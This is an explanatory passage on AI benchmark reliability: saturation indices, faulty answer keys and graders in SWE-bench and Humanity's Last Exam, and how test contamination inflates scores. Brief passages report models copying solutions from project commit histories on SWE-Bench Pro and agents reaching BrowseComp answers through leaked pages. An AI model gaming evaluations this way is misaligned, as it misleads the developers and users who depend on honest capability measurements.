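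Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated. Their definition doesn't depend on human performance, because a benchmark can still distinguish between models that all outperform people. By their index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

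They then tested which properties went with saturation:

- **Age.** The share of saturated benchmarks was 42.9% among those up to two years old and 54.5% among those older than five. This trend alone was not statistically significant, but age was one of the two most consistent predictors when they analysed all the properties together.
- **Test size.** Larger tests were less saturated, and size was the other consistent predictor.
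- **Expert curation.** Benchmarks that experts had put together were less saturated than others of comparable age. Some, including the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, remained unsaturated despite long use.
- **Popularity.** Heavily cited benchmarks were more saturated, but the link was no longer significant after an adjustment for age.
- **Format and language.** Open-ended answers gave no detectable protection over multiple choice, nor did varied wording over fixed templates. Multilingual tests looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.
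- **Secrecy.** There was no detectable difference between the 56 public benchmarks and the 4 private ones.

The item model can easily explain the age result. A fixed question's difficulty stays the same while new models become more able, so the pass rate moves towards 100% and the information the question provides falls towards zero. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers also contribute by repeatedly optimising against the same test, though they acknowledge that they cannot identify the cause from their data.

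The evidence for expert curation is weaker. Crowdsourced benchmarks in the sample tend to be much older (p = 0.0017). Experts may also simply write harder questions, in which case an equally hard crowdsourced test would last as long.

Four private benchmarks are too few to show whether secrecy helps. Even if secrecy had worked perfectly, with none of the four saturated and all 29 saturated benchmarks public, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, would give a two-sided p-value of 0.11, above the usual threshold of 0.05. This comparison would therefore probably show no significant difference even if secrecy helped a great deal. Akhtar and colleagues go too far when they advise designers that hidden test sets do not prevent saturation, although the advice may well be right, because models that cannot memorise the answers can still get better at a subject such as chemistry.

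### Working through the saturation index

The count of 29 depends on how the index treats uncertainty. It compares the gap between the top score, *s*₁, and the fifth score, *s*₅, with the standard error of that gap:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n_{\text{eff}}} + \dfrac{s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

*S* is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the error and near 0 when the gap is large. Saturation counts as high from 0.7, very high from 0.9, low below 0.3 and very low below 0.01. Akhtar and colleagues made the unusual choice of setting the effective size, *n*eff, to the square root of the number of questions, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands and they did not want the largest to dominate.

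The chemistry test has 400 questions, a top score of 90% and a fifth-highest score of 86%. With an effective size of 20, the standard error of the gap between those scores is √((0.09 + 0.1204)/20) ≈ 0.103, so *R* is 0.39 and *S* is 0.86, which counts as high saturation. With the full 400 questions, the standard error is 0.023, *R* is 1.74 and *S* is about 0.05, which counts as low saturation.

The two calculations use the same scores and differ only in the assumed test size. Akhtar and colleagues report the same sensitivity across their sample. When they switched to the full number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks (11 of 60) stayed in the same category. When they used the top three models instead of the top five, 48.3% did. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 in both cases. The index is therefore reasonable for judging which of two benchmarks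 is more saturated, but the claim that nearly half are saturated depends heavily on one setting.

The default is hard to justify statistically. It treats 400 questions as if they were 20, which would make sense only if most of them repeated one another. The formula also includes test size, so for any given gap, a larger test has a smaller error and therefore a lower index. The finding that large tests resist saturation thus follows partly from the formula itself.

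Using the full size also causes problems. On MATH-500, which has 500 mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The default index is 0.92, which fits a test that models have nearly finished. Counting all 500 problems lowers the index to 0.14 and moves the test to the low category, even though none of the five models missed more than nine problems. The categories also do not match statistical significance. The usual 95% threshold, *R* = 1.96, corresponds to an index of 0.02, so the difference between the first and fifth models on a benchmark in the low category may still not be significant.

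The index also does not measure how far scores are from the maximum. LiveBench, which its makers update regularly to limit contamination, has an index of 0.99, although its top models score only about 79%. This fits Akhtar and colleagues' definition of stagnation, and better models might spread the scores out again.

Finally, the formula treats the two models as if they had answered different questions. Suppose only the top model is right on 7% of the chemistry test's questions, and only the fifth-ranked model is right on another 3%. The standard error of their four-point difference is only 1.6 points, so the gap is significant. Leaderboards rarely publish the item-by-item results this calculation requires. A designer who has them should report the paired difference and its standard error, along with how far the best score is from the ceiling.

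### What is left after models reach expert level

Guo and colleagues' criterion, that questions should be near the average level of human experts, suited models that were near that level. The information formula depends on the ability of the model taking the test, not on human ability, and expert-level questions are easy for models well above the experts.

FrontierMath went from too hard to nearly solved in under two years. Epoch AI's *AI in math* describes it as a benchmark of expert-level problems meant to test the limits of the best systems; most of its problems are hidden, and OpenAI funded its creation. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best starting score as 2%, or 24% after the release of OpenAI's o3, and the best score at the end of 2025 as 40.7%. Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* gives a score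 of 94% by September 2026. If every problem had the average pass rate and *a* = 1, the information per problem would have risen from 0.02 to 0.24, then fallen to 0.06. Corrections may explain part of the late rise. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the audit raised scores but left the ranking broadly similar.

Forecasts are of limited help in planning for this. The median forecaster in Epoch AI's survey expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath for 2025, which was almost exactly right. But Todd, who was more optimistic about progress than most, predicted only 32% for the end of 2026.

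A score above the experts' on GPQA shows only that a model beats individual specialists at answering four-option multiple-choice questions in their own field. Humanity's Last Exam covers so many fields that no single person could do well on it, so "expert level" there refers to the people who wrote the questions rather than to a human score.

Designers can respond by writing harder questions. These are harder to check because fewer people can solve them, and benchmarks usually contain fewer of them. The hard subset of CritPt v2, a set of research-level physics problems, has 40 items, so a score of 50% has a standard error of 7.9 percentage points. Running each problem five times reduces the random variation in individual answers but does not enlarge the sample of problems. Problems that experts have not solved have no answer key, although in mathematics a proof checker can take its place.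 AI systems have produced computer-checked results on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

Longer tasks are another way to raise difficulty. Suppose a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 36% of such tasks, while one at 99% finishes 61%, so a small difference per step becomes a large one in the final score. Real agents can often notice and repair a mistake, so the effect is usually smaller. Long tasks also take more effort to build and run, which again limits their number. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, lists 66 tasks for Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has models work through a computer's command line, and 91 for the company's own AA-Briefcase. Those 91 tasks come from only four scenarios, so their results are probably not fully independent.

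*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, instead uses 544 simple prompts in groups of four close variants. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts. When a model had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

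The stricter rule spreads the scores out but does not necessarily make them more informative. If attempts were independent, a model at 97% would pass four in a row 88.5% of the time and one at 99% would do so 96.1% of the time. The gap grows from 2 points to 7.6, but the error grows too, so the two models are about as easy to tell apart as before. The stricter rule is preferable because it measures reliability, which matters to anyone who plans to use a model without checking every answer. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, a weakness that tests of specialised knowledge can easily miss.

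The remaining option is to retire the benchmark. Artificial Analysis now lists GPQA Diamond, MATH-500, the first version of CritPt (which is similar in difficulty to FrontierMath) and the original Humanity's Last Exam as legacy evaluations. Six of the nine tests in its current index give the model tools, and HLE-Diamond accounts for 10% of the index score. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers state in advance when they will revise or retire a benchmark, for example once the top models are statistically indistinguishable. They also point out that saturation can be good news. If the chemistry test is valid and its answer key is correct, scores near 100% mean that models can do that kind of chemistry.

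A retired benchmark can still show that a model has got worse. If a developer compresses a model to make it cheaper to run and its score on the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond falls from 88% to 70%, the drop is more than four standard errors.

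## Checking questions, answer keys and graders

A model that scores 90% on the 400-question chemistry test was marked wrong on 40 questions, and some of those marks may be the tester's fault. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six physics benchmarks and sort the errors into three categories. A model error is a wrong answer to a sound question. A grader error is a correct answer that the grader rejected. A benchmark error is a fault in the question or its reference answer, such as a missing assumption or a wrong sign. Of the 308 errors the physicists classified, 194 were benchmark errors, 95 grader errors and 19 model errors. The proportions are so lopsided partly because, on four of the six benchmarks, the physicists looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol, a strong OpenAI model, had failed on every attempt.

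### Five checks, in order

Before any model takes the test, people who did not write the questions solve them without seeing the answer key. Two chemists per question would mean 800 solutions for the chemistry test. If both reach the same answer and the key gives a different one, the key is probably wrong. If they disagree, the wording may be ambiguous. Asking them to read the author's solution instead would be quicker, but readers can easily miss a mistake in a plausible argument.

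Next, designers run strong models on the test and experts review every question the models fail, because wrong keys are concentrated among the failures, as they are when designers keep only questions that models fail. If 20 of the 400 keys are wrong, and a model misses those 20 questions along with 10% of the other 380, the experts can find all the wrong keys by reviewing 58 questions. A key is especially suspect when models from several developers give the same answer and it differs from the key.

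Some answers marked correct also need review. A model may match the key even when the question omits information needed to work out the answer, or when the model's own reasoning leads to a different answer. Either can mean that the model saw the answer in training or that the grader is too lenient. The most telling case is when a model matches a key that experts know is wrong.

The grader needs its own test. For a sample of questions, the designer writes correct answers in unusual forms, adds plausible wrong ones, and runs them all through the grader. If the key is 0.050 mol/L, the correct answers might include 50 mM, and the wrong ones might include 0.50 mol/L or a long reply that contains 0.050 but gives a different final answer.

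Ansari and colleagues give an example of a grader that would have failed this test. PHYBench, a set of physics problems, asks for the tension in a rope tied around three balls with a fourth ball of weight *P* resting on top. GPT-5.6-Sol answered *P*/(3√6), and the answer key gave √6*P*/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives the key, but the grader, which measures how much editing would turn one expression into the other, awarded zero. Grader errors accounted for 40 of the 56 rejected questions on PHYBench and 3 of the 22 on UGPhysics, whose grader includes a language model.

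Grading errors do not affect all models equally. Let *p* be the share of answers that are really correct, *a* the share of correct answers the grader rejects and *b* the share of wrong answers it accepts. The measured score is

$$s = (1-a)\,p + b\,(1-p)$$

If a grader rejects 5% of right answers (*a*) and accepts 2% of wrong ones (*b*), a model that is right 90% of the time scores 85.7%, and one that is right 50% of the time scores 48.5%. The stronger model loses 4.3 points and the weaker one 1.5. A tester who knows *a* and *b* can recover the true share of right answers from the score *s* as (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *a* − *b*). Testers should estimate both rates from a random sample of real model answers marked by hand, because answers written to cause grading errors would exaggerate the rates.

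The last step is to publish an error rate for the whole test. In the chemistry example, the experts found 20 faults among the 58 questions the model failed, but that is weak evidence of how many faults there are among the 342 it passed. Suppose they check a random 50 of those and find one fault. The best estimate is then that 2% of the 342, or about 7 questions, are faulty. That brings the total to 27 faults and the error rate to roughly 7%. Because the sample is small, a 95% interval for the passed questions runs up to about 11%, so the rate for the whole test could be as high as 14%.

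### SWE-bench Verified

Most programming tasks have many correct solutions, so coding benchmarks usually replace the written answer key with tests that the model's code must pass. SWE-bench, released in 2023, took its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task began as a problem that someone reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and a programmer later fixed. The model receives the report and the unrepaired code, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. Some of these tests check the repair, and others check that existing features still work.

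To clean up the benchmark, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks in 2024, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that this review missed many faults. The company re-examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks: 35.5% had tests that required a particular way of writing the fix, 18.8% had tests that checked for things the task did not specify, and 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

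The tests for the task pylint-4551 are too narrow. A user reports that a tool for drawing diagrams of Python programs ignores type hints, which mark what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import a function by that name. That name is not in the user's report, so a working fix that uses any other name fails with an import error.

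The tests for sympy-18199 are too broad. The task is to fix a function in a mathematics library that solves equations of the form *xⁿ* = *a* mod *p*. When *a* is divisible by *p*, zero is a solution, but the function omits it. The task description covers only this bug, but the tests also cover two other issues that the original programmer fixed in the same change. As a result, models often fixed the described bug correctly and still failed.

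The 59.4% comes to 82 tasks. If no correct fix could pass any of them, and the other 418 tasks were sound, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. A score above roughly 84% therefore needs an explanation. OpenAI describes the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so a few lucky guesses at a function name could raise a model's score slightly above the limit. Memorised solutions could raise it much further, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

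Lower scores can also mislead by understating how well a model does on sound tasks. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 tasks, including 31 of the flawed ones. Its score is 80%, but it passed 369 of the 418 sound tasks, or 88%. The overall score is lower even though it includes 31 passes that the model probably did not earn.

The overall fault rate is at least 16.4% (82 of 500), because OpenAI did not audit 362 of the tasks. o3 solved those 362 consistently, so their tests must accept some fixes, but they may also accept bad ones.

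### SWE-Bench Pro and the missing 30%

OpenAI's February announcement recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The next day, an independent auditor who had examined 100 of its tasks, chosen at random, strongly advised against switching. Many tests were too lenient. One task asked for a way to register on a website with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address. Another task had tests copied from a project that still contained a bug. These tests required an "is not one of" check to return false for the number 3 and a list without a 3, so a correct program would fail.

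A few months later, OpenAI audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the tests and explore the project files investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, forming an opinion before they saw the automated analysis, and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so the true share may be higher.

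The faults were mainly of four kinds:

- **Overly strict tests** reject working code because it differs from the original programmer's. OpenAI had previously called these narrow tests.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that a model could not reasonably infer. This is the new name for wide tests.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix can pass.
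- **Misleading prompts** point to the wrong behaviour. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description called for one space and the hidden test expected two.

Most of these faults come from how both benchmarks were built. Programmers write tests to confirm one particular change, often after long discussions with colleagues, and they have no reason to allow for other solutions. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models. It retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and did not name a replacement.

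The best score on the public tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score above 70% is possible even if 30% of the tasks are broken, because a broken task can also be too easy to pass. The following table shows how many passes could be due to low-coverage tests, on the generous assumption that the model solved every task the reviewers did not call broken.

| | Agent review | Engineers |
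|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Other tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Passes at a score of 80.3% | 587 | 587 |
| Passes that must be on broken tasks | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks with mainly low-coverage tests | about 30 | about 69 |
| Passes still to explain | about 26 | about 36 |

Low-coverage tests can therefore account for more than half of the excess, but not all of it. Models can sometimes guess an unstated requirement from the conventions in nearby code. Some also copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which led Artificial Analysis to drop SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June, The Decoder reports. With the replacement test, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73.

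Even code that passes a thorough set of tests may not be good enough to use. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the automated grader's marks with the decisions of maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. The share of model-written fixes that maintainers would accept was about 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the original human fixes. Part of the gap may reflect style or ease of maintenance, which the tests were not designed to measure, so it would be wrong to treat all 24 points as grader error.

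### An audit trail for every score

OpenAI published its overall findings from the two audits but no labels for individual tasks. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, objects to this and proposes a rule: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would accompany the score and cover:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed,
- which unstated details the tests require,
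- what the makers did to limit leaks,
- how much uncertainty remains,
- a second score on any cleaner subset.

Ganhotra wants the same from companies that report results on private benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its "Expert-SWE (Internal)" benchmark without disclosing what the tasks were or how it had checked them.

The complaint about labels is fair, because without them nobody outside OpenAI can calculate a model's score on the 418 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the audit did not fault, or check whether the engineers' judgements were reasonable. These judgements matter, since the two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro differed by 49 tasks, or 6.7% of the benchmark. Publishing labels for public tasks would reveal little that developers cannot already find. The owner of a private benchmark cannot publish every label without giving away its content, but could still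 report the number of faults of each kind and let an outside auditor see the rest.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) shows that task-level records are practical at scale. Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 each task's instructions, tests and files, and had it report faults with evidence and a suggested repair. The model covered 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, ranging from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment. It also flagged the pylint and sympy tasks without access to OpenAI's post. Wang and colleagues released all the findings.

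The 25.7% is only a rough estimate. When people checked 56 of the major faults, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If the 73% held for all the major faults, the rate would fall to about 19%. But automated auditing also misses faults. In a separate test on Terminal-Bench 2, an earlier version of the benchmark of command-line tasks, it found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers had independently decided to fix. Automated audits are useful for finding possible faults, but Wang and colleagues' results do not justify deleting tasks without human review.

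### Wrong keys in question sets

Question-and-answer benchmarks have simpler graders than coding benchmarks, but their answer keys can be just as unreliable. For example, in the 2024 project MMLU-Redux, Gema and colleagues rechecked MMLU questions and found errors in 6.49%. For a model that scored 88%, faulty questions could account for up to 54% of its apparent mistakes.

Humanity's Last Exam has a higher error rate. In 2025 the research company FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong or misleading when compared with published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks. Scale AI, one of the exam's organisers, then did its own check and found 18%. The figures may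 differ partly because the two checks used different standards, since a question can be misleading even when most experts would accept its answer.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, answer and worked solution, several models attempted the question eight times, and a second group of experts made the decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Two independent teams proposed corrections to those that seemed repairable, and the second group chose between the corrections or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remained uncertain, often because they depended on unstated assumptions or on specialist knowledge that the reviewers lacked.

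One of the wrong answers concerned speculative decoding, a way of speeding up language models. A small model drafts each token, and a larger model accepts it with a probability equal to the larger model's probability for that token divided by the smaller model's, capped at 1. The question asked how often tokens would be accepted if the same model did both the drafting and the accepting. The ratio is then exactly 1, so every token is accepted. The original key gave an answer below 1 because of tiny rounding differences between chips, which the question had not asked about.

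Some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the worked solution, which does not affect the score, so fewer than 1,143 keys were wrong. We can use the models' results to estimate how many revisions changed a question or answer. After the revisions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 9.95 points on all text-only questions and by 38.04 points on those with a changed question or answer. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up 9.95/38.04, or about 26%, of the text-only set. Results for most of the other models give almost the same share.

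The seven models that Zhai and colleagues list each gained 8 to 12 points overall, and none overtook a model that had outscored it. The faulty questions had distorted the absolute scores much more than the ranking. Models also became more confident after the experts repaired a faulty question, by 1.8 to 11.1 percentage points on average. Low confidence from a normally confident model may therefore help auditors decide which questions to check.

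GPT-5.6-Sol failed 98 of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam on every attempt. In an audit by Ansari and colleagues, physicists attributed 86 of these failures to faulty questions or keys, 4 to the grader and 8 to the model. After they removed the 86 questions, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The score rose because the test was smaller, not because the model got more answers right, since 47.3% of 202 questions is about 96 correct answers and 78.7% of the remaining 116 is about 91.

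Removing faulty questions is reasonable, but the physicists had not checked the 104 questions that the model passed at least once. If 20 of those were also faulty and the model had matched the answer key on all 20, removing them would lower the corrected score to about 74%. CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions on the theory of solids and liquids, provides stronger evidence. The physicists reviewed all 50 regardless of the model's answers, repaired 29 and dropped one. With the same grader, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% on the original set to 87.2% on the revised one.

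### Keys for models that match their authors

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is a test of 50 unpublished physics problems collected from specialists who already had solutions. Most of the problems would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra, working in Codex with web access, got 49 of the 50 right. Its score at first seemed lower because several more of its answers disagreed with the key. Chandra and colleagues consulted the specialists about these problems and learned that the original solutions contained subtle errors. After the specialists corrected them, Astra's answers to these problems all proved right.

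Chandra and colleagues asked for numbers instead of formulas to keep the grading simple, because people can write the same formula in many ways. One specialist's question was about the rate at which axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a solid. The final version added the solid's properties and two axion masses at which to calculate the rate. Some problems included values for irrelevant quantities, so that the list of inputs would not reveal what the formula depended on.

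Numerical answers did not remove all ambiguity. After the final runs, an automated check found two questions that did not fully specify their conventions, such as which of several standard definitions to use. Chandra and colleagues extended the key to accept every convention the tested models used. A future model that uses another legitimate convention could still be marked wrong, so anyone who reuses the problems should inspect failures on those two by hand.

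Checking only the answers that disagree with the key biases the score in the model's favour, because it can turn failures into passes but cannot find passes that should be failures. If Astra and a specialist had made the same mistake, the answer would still count as correct. This could well have happened, because some of the specialists used AI tools when solving their problems. Models can also share mistakes, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a key is right, and Zhai and colleagues do not accept it as proof.

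To reduce this bias, the person who reworks a disputed problem should not know which answer came from the model, and should preferably use another method, such as a numerical simulation to check a formula. They can also check many physics answers in a special case where the result is known. The designer should apply the same checks to a random sample of answers that agree with the key. With 50 problems it may be possible to recheck them all, which would take up to about 50 days of expert work. After any correction, the designer has to regrade every model, because the new key can lower one model's score as well as raise another's.

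## How test questions leak into training and how much scores rise

Even with a correct answer key and a reliable grader, a score can be too high if the model has already seen the questions. Exposure raises the score only if the model also remembers the answer and would otherwise have got the question wrong. Let *p* be the accuracy the model would have without a leak, *c* the share of questions that leaked and *r* the share of those whose answers the model remembers. If the leaked questions are as hard as the rest, the expected score is

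$$s = p + c\,r\,(1-p)$$

Suppose 160 of the 400 chemistry questions leak and models memorize the answers to half of them. A model that would have scored 70% now scores 76%, and one that would have scored 40% scores 52%. The weaker model gains twice as much because it would have missed twice as many of the memorized questions, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 24. If the leak reached only the weaker model, the gap would shrink to 18.

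### How questions and answers get in

Test questions leak most simply when training text includes verbatim copies of them, since many test sets are on the public web. *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a website that searches large collections of training text for benchmark questions, lists no matches for WinoGrande, a common-sense test. For SQuAD, a reading test, it lists rates from 1.5% to 40.1%. These rates roughly indicate *c*, but not how much scores rose, since a page may contain a question without its answer.

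A question can also reach the training data as a paraphrase or translation. A model that learns an answer from a German translation may well be able to give it in English, but a search for the English text will not find the translation.

Solutions can enter training data even if the benchmark itself does not. The original fixes for SWE-bench tasks, for example, are in the software projects' own histories and release notes. In one task from Django, a toolkit for building websites, the tests require a setting called `edit_only` that the task description does not clearly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recalled, while working on this task, that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1. That knowledge would be useful in ordinary programming, but here it revealed part of the answer.

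Synthetic training data modelled on a test is harder to classify. Developers often have a model write practice questions in the style of a benchmark, such as a chemistry test. If the questions teach chemistry, a higher score reflects a real gain in ability. If they mostly teach the recurring patterns of that test, the score rises by more than the ability does. If they are lightly reworded test questions, the test has leaked into the training data.

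### The paraphrased GPQA questions

A German consortium accidentally trained Soofi S, an open model for German and English, on paraphrased GPQA questions. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), who developed the model, disclose in their July report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, that one of their training datasets contained these questions, including some from the Diamond subset, in English and in machine-translated German.

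The dataset, QA-base, was meant to contain paraphrases of the training portions of 25 standard benchmarks. GPQA has no training portion, but its whole test is labelled "train", the default label on the data-sharing site Hugging Face. The developers' software selected data by label, so it included the GPQA test. The same mistake brought in three other tests (TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks), although the developers had not reported scores on those.

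Soofi S's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4% during annealing, the late phase of training that used QA-base. The gain of 11.1 points, about 22 of the 198 questions, can't be attributed to contamination alone, because annealing also included better data on code, mathematics and science. Other scores rose too, by 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9.0 on the science subjects in MMLU. To separate the two effects, the developers would need to repeat the training without the GPQA questions or test the model on new questions of the same kind.

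The score climbed gradually, so routine monitoring did not catch the leak. Outsiders found the test questions by reading the training data, which the consortium had published. Most developers keep their training data private, so a similar mistake elsewhere could easily go unnoticed.

Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA results, recalculated the averages for every model they had compared and released a corrected dataset. They now check each source against its original publication, which should prevent a repeat. They also screen training data for word sequences that appear in their tests, but this screening would probably have missed most of the paraphrases and translations that caused the incident.

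### Answers found during the test

A model with web access can find answers while it takes the test, even if its training data was clean. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this on six medical benchmarks in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, mainly with Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent that searches the web over many steps before it answers. They distinguish three levels of leakage: a search that returns links to a benchmark or exam site, a page that contains the question or its source text, and a page that contains both the question and the answer.

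Only the last level consistently helped. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the agent found explicit answers to 507 of 2,089 questions and got about 95% of those right. Excluding those 507 questions lowers its score from 87.3% to about 85%.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate the largest score inflation at 4%, on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The evidence for that figure looks weak. The agent scored 24.8% on the full set and 20.8% on the 77 questions with no sign of leakage, but the second score has a standard error of 4.6 points, and the two groups may differ in difficulty. The agent found explicit answers to only three questions. Excluding them would lower its score to 23.3%, a drop of 1.5 points.

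Leaks can be common and still have little effect. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent from Google, opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam set. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without. The gain was small because the agent missed so few questions without search. With *p* = 0.97 and *c* = 0.6, the formula gives a gain of only 1.8 points, even if the agent makes perfect use of the leaked answers.

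Anthropic found that leaks only slightly raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. It reports in the model's system card that some answers came from unintended solutions involving leaks, not from the research the questions were meant to require. An improved check flagged 11 such cases in a setup with several cooperating agents. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

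Rerunning the questions was a good choice. If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong, the score would have fallen by almost 0.9 points, mostly because of questions the model could answer properly.

### How many copies it takes

Researchers can measure how test questions in training data affect a score by deliberately adding copies of the test set. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* with the MATH benchmark, whose test set has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, about 1.4 million tokens. They used models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, and mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set into the training text. They trained a separate model from scratch for each combination of size and number of copies.

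With up to 10 copies, scores stayed near those of the clean models. Around 100 copies, they rose steeply, and heavily contaminated models solved nearly every problem. But the models had not learned any mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, models that had seen up to 316 copies scored between 0% and 0.04%, no better than clean ones. Rewording might be less effective against larger models, which can recognise a reworded question.

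The loss responded to far fewer copies. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a scaling law for the loss on the test set as computing power *C* increases:

$$L = E + C_0\,C^{-\alpha}$$

*E*, the loss that would remain with unlimited computing, was 3.594 for clean training text and 0.0347 with 316 copies of the test. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 3% and 97% for each correct token. With a single copy, almost all the models had a loss below 3.594. This suggests that one leaked copy can lower the loss more than any amount of extra computing, but the 3.594 figure is extrapolated from five small models.

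The copy counts in this experiment do not apply directly to large models. The experiment's largest model trained on about 6.9 billion tokens, and one copy of MATH made up 0.02% of them. Soofi S trained on about 27 trillion tokens, so it would take roughly 3,900 copies of MATH to make up the same share. But larger models in the experiment benefited more from any given number of copies, so the share alone does not reliably predict the effect either.

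Further training can hide or undo the effect of contamination. The researchers trained some models on up to 16 times the usual amount of text, using only new text. Clean models got better at predicting the test, while heavily contaminated ones got worse as the leaked text became a smaller part of what they had seen. The change from improving to worsening came at 32 copies of the test for the 34-million-parameter model but at only one copy for the 93-million-parameter model. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems also helped models with fewer than 10 copies and hurt those with more, which partly forgot the solutions they had memorised. A lower test score after fine-tuning may therefore mean that the model has forgotten answers rather than got worse at mathematics.

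### Why long answers are harder to memorise

To use a memorised solution, a model has to reproduce it token by token. If it gets each token right 99% of the time, it completes a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. In practice, later tokens become easier because the text so far gives more clues. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the loss at token *t* as

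$$L_t \approx E + A\,t^{-\alpha}$$

The sum of these losses determines the chance of reproducing a whole solution. If *E* is above zero, every token carries some risk of error, so the chance falls exponentially with length. If *E* is close to zero and *α* is above 1, the losses shrink so fast that their sum stays finite, and the model can reproduce a solution of almost any length. If *E* is close to zero but *α* is smaller, the chance still falls towards zero, but more slowly.

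Accuracy also depends on temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token. In the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% at 400 tokens.

Across all lengths, the same change cut scores by a factor of up to 40 in heavily contaminated models and about 2 in models trained on 10 copies or fewer. A tester could use an unusually large drop as a warning sign of contamination, though not as proof, since clean models lose accuracy too. Multiple-choice tests offer less protection, because a model only has to memorize one letter per question.

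### How much larger models gain

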